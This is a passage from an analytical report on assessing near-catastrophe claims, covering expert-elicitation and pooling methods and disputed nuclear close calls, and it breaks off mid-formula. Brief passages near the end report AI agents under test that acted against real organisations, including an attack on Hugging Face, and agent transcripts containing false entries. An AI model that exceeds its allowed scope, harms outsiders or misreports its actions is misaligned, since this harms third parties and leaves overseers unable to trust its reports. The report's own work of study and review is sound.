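In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on questions about natural resources. Pooled judgements were almost always better than individual ones. In a modified Delphi approach, experts answer, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This removed ambiguities of wording and improved the judgements further. The result is good evidence for a second round, though questions about natural resources have answers that can eventually be measured.

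Members who still disagree after the second round should be left to disagree. IDEA combines the final answers with a formula, so nobody has to accept a compromise to finish the meeting.

### What FOCUS found

IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, tried to find out which procedures produce better counterfactual judgements by having hundreds of people make predictions about simulated worlds. It used simulations because no one can check a counterfactual about the real world, whereas a computer can rerun a simulated one with one condition changed and show what would have happened. The agency wanted better counterfactuals because every lesson of the form "we would have avoided this if we had done that" is one. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there was little evidence that organisations usually draw the right lessons.

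One of the research teams, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), compared ways to combine answers in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*. They put participants into teams of three and trained them for an hour on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi. Each team spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions. Members first studied the background and comparable cases. Each then set out a causal model with at least five factors, made a forecast, discussed disagreements with the team, and revised.

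Team answers were most accurate when based on each member's earlier and later forecasts, rather than only the final ones. This is surprising because people should know more after a discussion, although most of the analysis came before the first forecasts. Including the earlier forecasts improved the error score by only 0.0066. Giving more weight to members whom their teammates were confident in made the answers slightly worse. A review panel should therefore keep its first-round estimates and be wary of weighting estimates by reputation.

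Widmer and colleagues compared pooling rules with each other. They didn't compare their method with unaided judgement, so their result doesn't show that the method makes people better at counterfactuals. Another team in the programme, McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, had analysts work out several possible paths before making a forecast (*Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis*, 2021). They adapted this approach to five sets of problems, which shows that it is flexible but doesn't show that it is accurate.

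The most encouraging claim comes from Scoblic and colleagues, who wrote that research in simulated worlds had reinforced earlier evidence that top forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities. Calibration means that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. They made the claim in a single sentence. Tetlock was also not a neutral observer, since Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that he and his colleagues formed a team to compete in the tournament.

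It is doubtful how far any of this applies to a real crisis, because nobody can learn the rules behind Beijing's decisions as FOCUS participants could learn the rules of their game in an hour. The same limitation applies to a more recent project, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which uses saved games of Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilisations. The researchers change one thing in a saved game, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, then run the game on to score the forecasts. The opponents follow fixed rules, and the researchers warn that skill at forecasting the game may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries.

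In their small human pilot, ten people answered 24 ordinary forecasting questions about two of these worlds, and the average forecasts scored only about as well as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Replacing the panel with an AI model would not be safe either. In a companion analysis that Lee and colleagues describe, about half of the treasury outcomes at the longest time horizons fell below the model's 10th-percentile forecast.

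FOCUS applies more directly to the behaviour of AI agents, because investigators can rerun an agent much as IARPA's teams could rerun a game. A laboratory could show a panel the logs from an incident, ask how often the agent would have attacked an outsider with its safeguards on, and then rerun the agent to check the panel's estimates.

### Weighting members by their record

Such replays could also supply the test questions for Cooke's method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for expert judgement of risk. Experts estimate quantities that nobody knows, and also answer calibration questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each question, they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true answer. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the true answer for about 13 or 14 out of 15 calibration questions. Experts who do well, and whose ranges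 are also narrow enough to be informative, get more weight in the final result.

The oyster study used 15 calibration questions, and the organisers barred the two specialists who helped write them from judging. For the ship, questions could cover how many merchant vessels US forces boarded in a given month, or how long Beijing took to respond to past incidents at sea. But someone may know a great deal about boardings and still misjudge a government's willingness to fight. Weights based on such questions are therefore easier to defend for judgements about the boarding than for judgements about whether violence would lead to war.

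If a panel has no time for calibration questions, it can still train its members. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts by 6 to 11%. But those forecasts were about real events, not counterfactuals.

### Combining the estimates

Suppose a panel of three finishes its second round with estimates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.05 for the chance that the false report would have led to war. The arithmetic mean (the sum divided by three) is 0.017, or about one in 59. The geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is 0.0017, or about one in 585. The choice of formula changes the finding about tenfold without any new evidence about China.

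The arithmetic mean is defensible when members hold rival theories and any of them could be right. If each theory has a one in three chance of being correct, the probability of war is the average of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.05, or about 0.017. Nearly 98% of that comes from the highest estimate, which is reasonable if that theory deserves a third of the weight. If the panel gives it only a 5% chance of being right and splits the other 95% equally between the other two, the probability falls to about 0.003.

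The geometric mean is defensible when members share a theory and the same evidence, and their estimates differ because each is wrong by some factor. An estimate ten times too high then cancels out one ten times too low. But a single very low estimate can greatly reduce the geometric mean. If the lowest estimate were 0.0000001 instead of 0.0001, the geometric mean would fall tenfold, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

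This procedure deliberately picks people whose theories differ, so the arithmetic mean with stated weights is usually the better choice. The panel should decide on the formula before anyone sees the numbers. It should also explain how it chose its members, because both means depend on who was invited. A fourth member who also answered 0.05 would raise the arithmetic mean to 0.025 and the geometric mean to 0.004.

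A panel should multiply each member's probabilities for the steps together before averaging across members. The two invented reviewers put the chance of catastrophe from the malicious code at 0.000025 and 0.009, and the arithmetic mean of those totals is 0.0045. If the panel averaged their figures for each step first and then multiplied, it would get 0.0018, because this mixes one reviewer's high figures with the other's low ones. The geometric mean is the same either way.

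Forecasting teams sometimes push the pooled answer towards 0 or 1, which they call extremising. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, gives the example of raising 70% to 85%. The reasoning is that each person has only part of the information and would be more certain with all of it. This doesn't apply to a review panel whose members have mostly read the same file, and extremising would only make a small estimate smaller.

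### Writing the finding

A panel can do all this well and still mislead readers with the last paragraph of its report. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for American intelligence agencies, is a helpful model for writing that paragraph. According to HSToday, the standards cover sourcing, explaining uncertainty, arguing logically, and distinguishing information from assumptions.

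Words alone are too imprecise, because people attach very different numbers to phrases such as "likely" or "nearly impossible". The directive pairs its phrases with percentages, but its lowest band, "almost no chance", runs from 1% to 5%. That is too coarse for a near-catastrophe claim, since the difference between one in 50 and one in 50,000 may determine how much an organisation should spend.

Here is a weak wording of a verdict on the ship:

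> The AI-generated report nearly caused a war between the United States and China. Only the vigilance of officials prevented a catastrophe, and the risk remains serious.

The panel with the three estimates could write this instead, with an invented range for the boarding:

We estimated the danger while the boarding team was preparing and before officials had re-examined the report. We put the chance that the boarding would have gone ahead at 30% to 70%. We think war between the United States and China, meaning at least 1,000 battle deaths within a year, was unlikely, but we could not agree on a single figure. Our three estimates were 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. We disagree mainly about whether a deadly clash would have spread, and the file contains no direct evidence on this. We have assumed that press accounts of the preparations are accurate. We would lower our estimates if records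 showed that no commander had approved the boarding, or that the rules required officials to re-examine the report. We would raise them if officials re-examined it only by chance, or if Chinese warships had orders to protect the vessel.

Almost no discovery about the ship could disprove "brink of war." The second version is longer, but someone could show that it is wrong. It defines the outcome and the starting point, gives a range, identifies the step with the least evidence, and commits the panel to changing its mind for particular reasons.

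A press officer will still want a one-sentence summary. The panel should write it, because otherwise someone else will write a worse one. For example, "The boarding might well have gone ahead, but war was unlikely" is short and accurate.

### Whether to rate closeness at all

Some investigators would skip the estimate and only recommend repairs. Those who work under a no-blame system, as in civil aviation, have good reasons to prefer this. At Austin, the case for surface detection equipment is much the same whether the chance of a collision that morning was 10% or 60%. A rating could also discourage reporting, because a controller may be less open about a mistake if the report will describe it as nearly killing 131 people. A low rating gives managers an excuse to do nothing, even if the rating depends on a guess about what a foreign government would have done.

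Ratings can also direct attention to dangers that people already recognise. A Georgetown University news story describes research, using data from 1990 to 2007, which found that airlines learned from near misses in recognised categories that had caused accidents before. They may have failed to use the information from other kinds of near miss. An unfamiliar kind of AI failure could easily get a low score only because it has never hurt anyone.

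Organisations can't repair everything at once, and some repairs have serious drawbacks. A rule that three people must verify every intelligence report would prevent some false alarms but delay some urgent warnings. To decide whether the rule is worthwhile, officials need some idea of how much danger it removes. Investigators who decline to rate incidents still have to choose which to investigate, so they rank them anyway, for reasons that nobody else can examine.

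The ranking should also include severity, because ranking by closeness alone can put the wrong repair first. Suppose one weakness had a 1 in 10 chance of killing two people and another had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000. The first came much closer to causing deaths, but the second has the higher expected toll, 1 death compared with 0.2. But if the second probability could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the second weakness's expected toll is between 0.01 and 10 deaths, and the panel can't tell which weakness is worse. The panel should then say so and consider what each repair would cost.

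Cheap repairs don't require an estimate of the danger. For example, the military could require a label on AI-written intelligence without first settling how close the ship came to causing a war. An estimate is worth making when a repair is expensive or competes with others for the same money. It is also worth making when politicians or journalists are already using a near-catastrophe claim to argue for a new law, because their claim goes unchallenged if the review doesn't address it. In such cases, one team can investigate the causes and recommend repairs while a separate panel estimates the danger, so that people who talk to the investigators aren't also helping to decide how bad their mistake will look.

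## What the disputes over nuclear close calls teach reviewers

People have argued about nuclear close calls for longer than about any other near-catastrophe claims. Governments have declassified papers on many of them, so reviewers can check early accounts against the records. The papers can't prove whether a war would have followed, but they sometimes show that a popular story gets the date wrong or misidentifies the last barrier to war.

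| Close call | What went wrong | The step in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, January 1961 | A bomber broke up and dropped two hydrogen bombs | Could the break-up have turned the last switch? |
| Submarine B-59, October 1962 | American ships harried a Soviet submarine that had a nuclear torpedo | How close did the captain come to firing it? |
| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | American screens showed Soviet attacks that did not exist | Could a false display have led to a launch order? |
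| Petrov's alarm, September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system falsely detected American missiles | Would Soviet leaders have fired before any bomb landed? |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | A NATO exercise may have looked like preparation for war | Did Soviet leaders fear an attack? |

### Goldsboro: one switch or nineteen steps

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in flight near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell from it. An explosion would have been about 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

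A bomb of this type had to go through a series of steps before it could explode. In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) traced them using papers and an internal film from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out an arming pin that only the crew were supposed to pull. As the bomb fell, a generator supplied power, pressure switches operated, a parachute opened, a timer ran, and batteries came on. The impact with the ground then set off the signal to fire. One switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe", so the bomb didn't explode.

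In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in a secret memo that only this simple switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He thought a short circuit in a disintegrating aircraft could credibly have armed the bomb. Maggelet (2013), who writes about nuclear weapons accidents, calls such fears hysteria and puts the bomb 19 steps from detonation. He points out that two crew members had to apply aircraft power at a specific voltage and for a specific time before the switch could turn.

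The two men disagree about whether torn wiring could have supplied that power by accident. Counting the completed steps doesn't help answer this, because a bomb that falls out of an aircraft with its pin pulled completes most of them by itself. Those barriers shared a cause of failure, so they protected people much less than the same number of independent barriers would have.

The evidence about the switch is mixed. In the film, Sandia's engineers mention about 30 incidents in which this kind of switch operated inadvertently. But nobody can turn that count into a probability for Goldsboro without knowing how many switches were in service and what set off each one. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), from the National Security Archive at George Washington University, reports that the impact with the ground turned the other bomb's switch to "armed". The impact also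 damaged the switch's contacts, and the timer had never started the high-voltage battery because the parachute had not opened, so this bomb was not close to exploding.

Sandia's analysts completed a detailed report within weeks, but the Air Force told the public there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a closed meeting that a nuclear explosion had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance". Jones's memo became public in 2013 and Sandia's report in 2014. Until then, even a careful reviewer outside the government could have reached the wrong conclusion.

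Officials had also been more certain than their evidence justified. In 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an inadvertent detonation "approaches zero". Sandia's experts reviewed the whole stockpile in the mid-1970s and found that they could not predict when a weapon would detonate in certain accident conditions. William Stevens, a former Sandia official, later wrote that such risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known", as the National Security Archive (2022) reported.

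The catastrophe at Goldsboro would have been a nuclear explosion in North Carolina. A Sandia study in 1959 warned that someone might mistake an accident for the start of a war, but Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that an accidental detonation would probably not lead to escalation in most cases. A reviewer who accepts Jones's judgement about the switch therefore has no reason yet to say that Goldsboro almost started a war.

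### B-59: different memories of the same night

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. Burr and Blanton (2002) reported in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the US Navy did not know the submarine was carrying a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) reported that the crew were suffering from extreme heat and equipment breakdowns.

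The story became famous in October 2002, when Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world" (Lawrence Journal-World, *Papers*). Vasili Arkhipov was a senior officer on board. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before the crew could fire the torpedo, and only Arkhipov refused (Wikipedia, *Soviet submarine B-59*).

Vadim Orlov, who was also on board, remembered it differently. In his account, published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted "We're going to blast them now!" But Savitsky then controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting both Arkhipov and the deputy political officer.

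Arkhipov, in a 1997 talk in Moscow, placed the danger at a later moment, after the submarine had surfaced. He said that an American plane blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights, and that the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive. Once they were under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at them or around them. According to a press report that the National Security Archive reproduces, Arkhipov played down both his own role and how close Savitsky had come to firing. The Archive still thinks the talk implicitly confirms that the captain could have used the torpedo that night.

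These accounts imply different causal chains. In Orlov's account, the danger comes from an exhausted captain's anger, and the barriers are his self-control and the two officers he consulted. In Arkhipov's, the danger comes from mistaking a signal for an attack, and the barrier is somebody recognising the signal within a few seconds. Both could have happened on the same night, but a reviewer shouldn't combine the most dramatic parts of each into a story that no witness told.

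The witnesses also had reasons to shape their accounts. Arkhipov was speaking at an anniversary conference about Savitsky, a fellow officer, and may have been protecting him. Orlov's version first reached a wide public forty years after the event, when Arkhipov was no longer alive to respond. Neither man left a record from that night. When the Archive published more translations in 2022, History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger* carried the claim that the captain "panicked and came close to launching", although Arkhipov's account was more cautious.

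Even if Savitsky had given the order, the crew would have had to prepare and fire the torpedo. President Kennedy would then have had to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack on American ships. Anyone who says that Arkhipov prevented a nuclear war is assuming how Kennedy would have responded, and accounts of what happened aboard the submarine cannot support that assumption.

### NORAD: a false alarm is not yet a launch decision

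NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, collects warnings from satellites and radars. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because a simulation for testing computers had somehow passed into the live display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

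In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded President Carter an explanation from Defense Secretary Harold Brown. Brown wrote that officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The officers judged the attack false in under six minutes, nobody called the top-level conference that would have included the president, and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown concluded that the system had worked.

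Other accounts conflict with this. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that bomber crews boarded their planes and that leaders "decided against retaliation". The headline of a later National Security Archive posting states that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Brown was close to the evidence, but he was also defending his own department. Reviewers could use base logs to settle whether crews boarded their planes. But "decided against retaliation" is misleading if nobody had yet asked the only person who could order it.

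More false alarms followed in 1980. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023) reconstructed the events of 3 June from declassified papers and a Senate report, which differ on some details. Times in the table are Washington time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | It orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
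| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | The screen has cleared, and crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | The screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 02:39 | A duty officer at the Pentagon calls a conference |
| 02:49 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference, one level below the president's |
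| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |

A computer chip worth less than 50 cents had apparently been inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have shown zero missiles. NORAD sent these messages constantly to check its circuits for faults, but the checks introduced a new source of error.

The officers had direct data from some of the sensors, and NORAD told them within minutes that there was no attack. According to the Senate report, staff at all the command posts were convinced that the data were wrong, but the duty officer still raised the conference to a higher level. The report explains this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project considers that explanation too generous and thinks the officers followed their checklists because they had no checklist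 for a display they didn't trust.

Three days later, after NORAD had returned its computers to the same configuration to find the fault, the false display reappeared. This time the Pentagon's conference lasted about two minutes. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, notes that the conference stayed below the threat assessment level. The Pentagon had apparently learned from the earlier mistake, but Strategic Air Command again sent crews to start their engines and kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

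Published accounts disagree about which of these incidents the best-known detail belongs to. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles, then a second call about 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. The Archive's 2012 account and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) both date this to November 1979. But the current version of the same essay, Kimball (2019), dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the time of night, and Brzezinski's assistant William Odom wrote that he had listened to the June conference call. If that date is right, a reviewer who used Gates's story to show how close November 1979 came to war would have attached the most frightening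 evidence to the wrong event.

Gates was also repeating what Brzezinski had told him. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski was about to inform the president, who would still have had to believe the warning and order an attack while the satellites and radars showed nothing. That is several steps from a launch, though the steps might have taken only a few minutes. The US Air Force had wanted missiles it could fire within minutes since the late 1950s (National Security Archive, 2019).

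Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, asked what would have happened if the Soviet Union had tested missiles during a false alarm, so that the sensors detected genuine launches. This was a realistic worry. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes a conference in March 1980 after Soviet launches near the Kuril Islands, when one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

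A rough calculation suggests that Sagan's scenario was unlikely on any one night. According to the Senate report, officers judged fewer than 100 events a year to be potential threats to North America. If 100 such events were spread evenly over a year, the chance that at least one would begin during a given 33-minute false alarm is about 0.6%, or one in 160. For a six-minute alarm it is about 0.1%. Officers would also have had to mistake one or two real missiles for the hundreds on their screens. But each false alarm added to the chance that the scenario would eventually happen, and during a crisis people would have been more ready to believe the alarm.

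In a June 1980 memo quoted by Time, Brown told Carter that misleading computer warnings would recur, but that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action because people would check them. The known facts support only the weaker claim that such action was very unlikely. Later that month, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders not to raise their forces' readiness on computer-generated warnings without confirmation. That order would have been unnecessary if human checks had already worked as well as Brown implied.

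Both sides of the dispute are also arguing about current policy. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants the United States to take its land-based missiles off high alert, and false alarms are among its best arguments. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, defends those missiles and argues that the Senate report refutes the claim that false warnings nearly led to war. Both sides cite the same few minutes of 1979 and 1980, so a reviewer should check the timeline before relying on either account.

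### Petrov and the officers above him

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites falsely indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says his decision may have prevented an all-out nuclear war.

Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), praises Petrov's judgement but doubts that he prevented a war. The early-warning computer passed such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three levels above Petrov would assess them: the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig also says that the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory and then retaliate with whatever missiles had survived, whereas in the popular story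 it would have launched as soon as it detected an attack.

According to Podvig's 2025 paper, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leadership first had to issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for sending a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for explosions before asking for an order to fire. Even then, leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion.

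Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, took the opposite view. He thought top leaders would have decided to retaliate if they had been told an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to respond. The two men disagree more about what Soviet leaders would have done with a warning that looked genuine than about Petrov.

Podvig's case is stronger on procedure, because it draws on books and interviews with people who worked on the Soviet system. But he acknowledges that documents about Soviet accidents are "virtually nonexistent" and that leaders don't always follow plans. His 2022 claim that someone would certainly have recognised the alarm as false therefore goes beyond his evidence. He also wrote, more cautiously, that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

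It is easier to defend the narrower claim that if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, his superiors might have had to decide within minutes whether to issue the preliminary command. Podvig thinks the threshold for issuing that command was not especially high, since it was not an order to launch. Petrov may therefore have prevented a dangerous step even if he didn't prevent a war.

People often name the last person they know about as the last barrier. Reporters could interview Petrov, but the officers above him remained anonymous. The story has been popular in Western media since 1993, according to PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020). By then, the Soviet state that could have supplied the rest of the story no longer existed. To avoid this mistake, a reviewer can imagine the hero making the wrong decision, then write down who would have received it and what they would have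 had to do next.

### Able Archer: a verdict that changed twice

Able Archer 83 was a NATO command exercise in November 1983 in which staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. No machine failed, but some people claim that Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and might have struck first.

Soviet forces did react by moving air units in East Germany and Poland to a higher state of readiness. But an American intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed, finding that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" without meaning to. The report became public only in October 2015, after the National Security Archive fought for 12 years to obtain it, according to The World's *Declassified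 document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

Then the historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that there had been no such scare. He used records from Warsaw Pact countries, whose officials followed the exercise closely and understood that it was only an exercise. In his view, later writers built up the myth that the world came close to war in November 1983.

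The dispute is mainly about what Soviet leaders believed. The National Security Archive has published several relevant Soviet documents. Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov admitted in *Pravda* on 19 November 1983 that it was hard to tell a NATO exercise from an attack. In September 1984, KGB head Viktor Chebrikov wrote in a secret letter that the service's most important task was not to miss a real threat of a nuclear strike.

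Ustinov's statement was public and may have been meant to pressure NATO, so Chebrikov's secret letter is better evidence of real concern. But Chebrikov was writing ten months later about the KGB's work in general, and a government can worry constantly about a surprise attack without thinking one is imminent.

The higher readiness of the air units is also ambiguous. Suppose Soviet commanders would have raised readiness 90% of the time if they feared an attack, and 45% of the time if they were merely being careful during a large exercise. The higher readiness would then double the odds that they feared an attack. An analyst who had put the chance of real fear at 10% beforehand should raise it to only about 18%.

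Miles's evidence is also limited. Files in Warsaw or East Berlin can show what allied officers knew, but a few men in Moscow would have made the decision, and their papers are mostly closed. A reviewer can reasonably conclude that his work makes it less likely that there was a serious war scare, but that the question is still open.

Even if some leaders were afraid, they would still have had to choose to attack first. Soviet strategic forces were built mainly to retaliate, so the Soviet procedure that counts against the popular story about Petrov also counts against this claim. The objection is weaker here because leaders who expected war might have changed their plans, whereas nobody would have changed nuclear doctrine during the few minutes of Petrov's alarm.

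### Luck, prudence and control

Scholars who study the whole series of close calls disagree about why none ended in disaster. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan compared two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. According to high reliability theory, good design, backup systems and training can prevent nearly all serious accidents. According to normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, some systems are so complex, and their parts affect each other so quickly, that serious accidents will eventually happen whatever managers do. Sagan had expected the history of American nuclear forces to support high reliability theory, but concluded that normal accidents theory explained it better.

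Sagan looked for signs that safety measures caused new problems and that organisations failed to learn, so his argument doesn't depend on any one incident having come close to war. NORAD's circuit check was one safeguard that went wrong. He also criticised officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the command system's design was at fault. The main difficulty with his view is that several decades passed without the accident he warned of. That is compatible with his theory if such accidents are rare, but it is also what an optimist would expect.

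In 2014 Patricia Lewis, Heather Williams, Benoît Pelopidas and Sasan Aghlani published *Too Close for Comfort* at Chatham House, a London research institute. They described thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used, and concluded that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by going against protocol. Pelopidas went further in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), arguing that some crises ended well for reasons nobody controlled, and that scholars and officials who ignore this become too confident that they could manage the next one.

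Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, reached nearly the opposite conclusion the same year in *"On the Brink" – Really?* He reviewed 25 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and argued that most had been far from nuclear war. He thought prudent leaders and working safeguards explained the absence of nuclear use better than luck did.

Part of this disagreement is about whether a sensible human decision counts as luck or good design. Petrov's judgement was luck if the next officer on the rota would have confirmed the alarm, and good design if almost any trained officer would have rejected it. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were all professional soldiers taught to obey orders, whereas he had a civilian education. If he was right about them, it was partly luck that he was on duty that night. But he was judging colleagues who had never faced the same alarm. The levels of command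 above him were also there by design, whoever was on duty.

Tertrais credits people for decisions that turned out well, while Pelopidas warns that similar decisions may not turn out well again. Both positions are compatible with a 90% chance that a duty officer rejects a false alarm, and stating that probability is more informative than choosing between "luck" and "prudence".

The number of close calls depends on the rule for including them. Goldsboro isn't among Chatham House's thirteen cases because nobody came close to using the bombs deliberately. Podvig similarly separates events that could have started a chain leading to nuclear use from accidents that could have set off a weapon. A list of American threat assessment conferences would include the Soviet launches of March 1980 and an alarm in October 1979, described by the National Security Archive, when a radar in Oregon misidentified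 a space object as a missile. It would leave out the alarm of 6 June 1980.

The number of known close calls also depends on record-keeping. On 28 May 1980, displays at two command centres briefly showed thousands of missiles, and nobody called a conference. NORAD told Senate investigators that computer or communications errors of this kind happened two or three times a year, but it did not record them before June 1980. The Soviet record is even thinner, although Podvig thinks the most serious incidents are known. A longer American list of close calls may therefore reflect better records rather than more dangerous forces.

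### What carries over to AI incidents

The closest parallel is a false machine output that people have to check. In June 1980 officers saw hundreds of missiles on a screen, and in the 2026 ship case officials read that a vessel was carrying nuclear components. Separate evidence protected people in 1980, because the officers could look at data that had not passed through the faulty computer. For an AI-written report, the equivalent is the report's source material, and a check that relies only on the model's summary is much weaker.

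The officers also knew roughly how their display worked. In a thought experiment, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project replaces the numbers on that night's display with an AI system's assessment of the situation. A call to NORAD might then not resolve the alarm, because NORAD's staff might not know how the system had reached its conclusion. The 1980 alarm gives this scenario some support, because officers took half an hour to end it even though all of them reportedly thought it was false and the display showed only a count of missiles.

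The 1979 incident, in which a simulated attack passed from a NORAD test into a live warning system, has another parallel in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute acted against real organisations. In each case people had connected a test to the real world more closely than they intended. After the 1979 incident, Brown prohibited staff from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance warning. A reviewer of an AI test can similarly check what the agents could reach, whatever scope their instructions set.

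Other comparisons are less useful because AI systems change so fast. Historians could spend forty years studying NORAD's alarms partly because the command system kept the same basic design long enough for their findings to matter. A developer may replace an AI model within months, and a verdict that takes ten years will be about a system nobody runs. Findings about people stay useful for longer. If staff ignored an alert because alerts were usually false, they may ignore the next model's alerts for the same reason.

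Nuclear close calls also have only a few possible endings, such as a launch or an accidental detonation. AI incidents might lead to a mistaken military strike, damaged software in hospitals, or help for someone making a biological weapon. These outcomes have different causal chains and barriers. Putting them into one list of "AI close calls" would make it even harder to set rules for what to include, because two incidents on the list might have nothing in common except the technology.

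Reviewers of AI incidents often have much better records than reviewers of nuclear close calls. Nobody recorded what Savitsky said aboard B-59, but METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts of what OpenAI's agents did and wrote. The reasoning in the transcripts may be incomplete and some entries were false, but investigators can at least compare them with other logs. Reviewers can also correct mistaken claims sooner. OpenAI and its outside reviewers published their reports about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, while Sandia's analysis of Goldsboro became public only after 53 years. Even quick reports may leave things out, though, and military uses of AI may stay as secret as nuclear accidents did.

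The arguments that make some nuclear close calls look less dangerous depend on barriers that most AI systems lack. Podvig can respond to the Petrov story by pointing to three further levels of command and to missiles that could not fire in peacetime. An AI agent that uploads a package to a public software index may have no one above it. Someone who doubts that an AI incident was a close call therefore has to name the person or device that would have caught the error, rather than assume that somebody senior would have. But most AI systems aren't connected to anything as destructive as a nuclear arsenal, so a missing barrier will usually expose people to a much smaller loss.

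Military command is an exception, since it already has several levels of review. AI could weaken that review without removing any of the levels. In 1980 the American command centres received the same false message from NORAD, but they could compare it with warnings directly from some of the satellites and radars. If one AI system interpreted all the sensor data for every centre, officers at each level would still check the warning, but they would all rely on the same source to do so.

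## Using near misses to estimate future risk

Officials who read a review of one incident usually want to know how likely the catastrophe is in the coming years. A near miss gives them a reason to raise their estimate, because a dangerous event happened, and a reason to lower it, because the barriers held.

Someone who uses only half of this evidence can draw almost any conclusion from a list of near misses. After thirteen false alarms, one person may say that war nearly broke out thirteen times, and another that the safeguards have a perfect record. A reviewer can combine the two halves by multiplying them:

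annual risk = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

This is strictly the expected number of catastrophes per year, but when that number is small, it is almost the same as the probability of at least one in a year.

### What a count alone can show

Suppose there were n near misses in T years, and none became a catastrophe. The first factor is n/T. The second is harder to estimate because there are no catastrophes to count, so the reviewer has to start with a prior, which states how likely each possible value seemed before anyone looked at the record. A uniform prior treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n safe endings, Bayes' rule then gives an average of 1/(n + 2), so the annual risk is:

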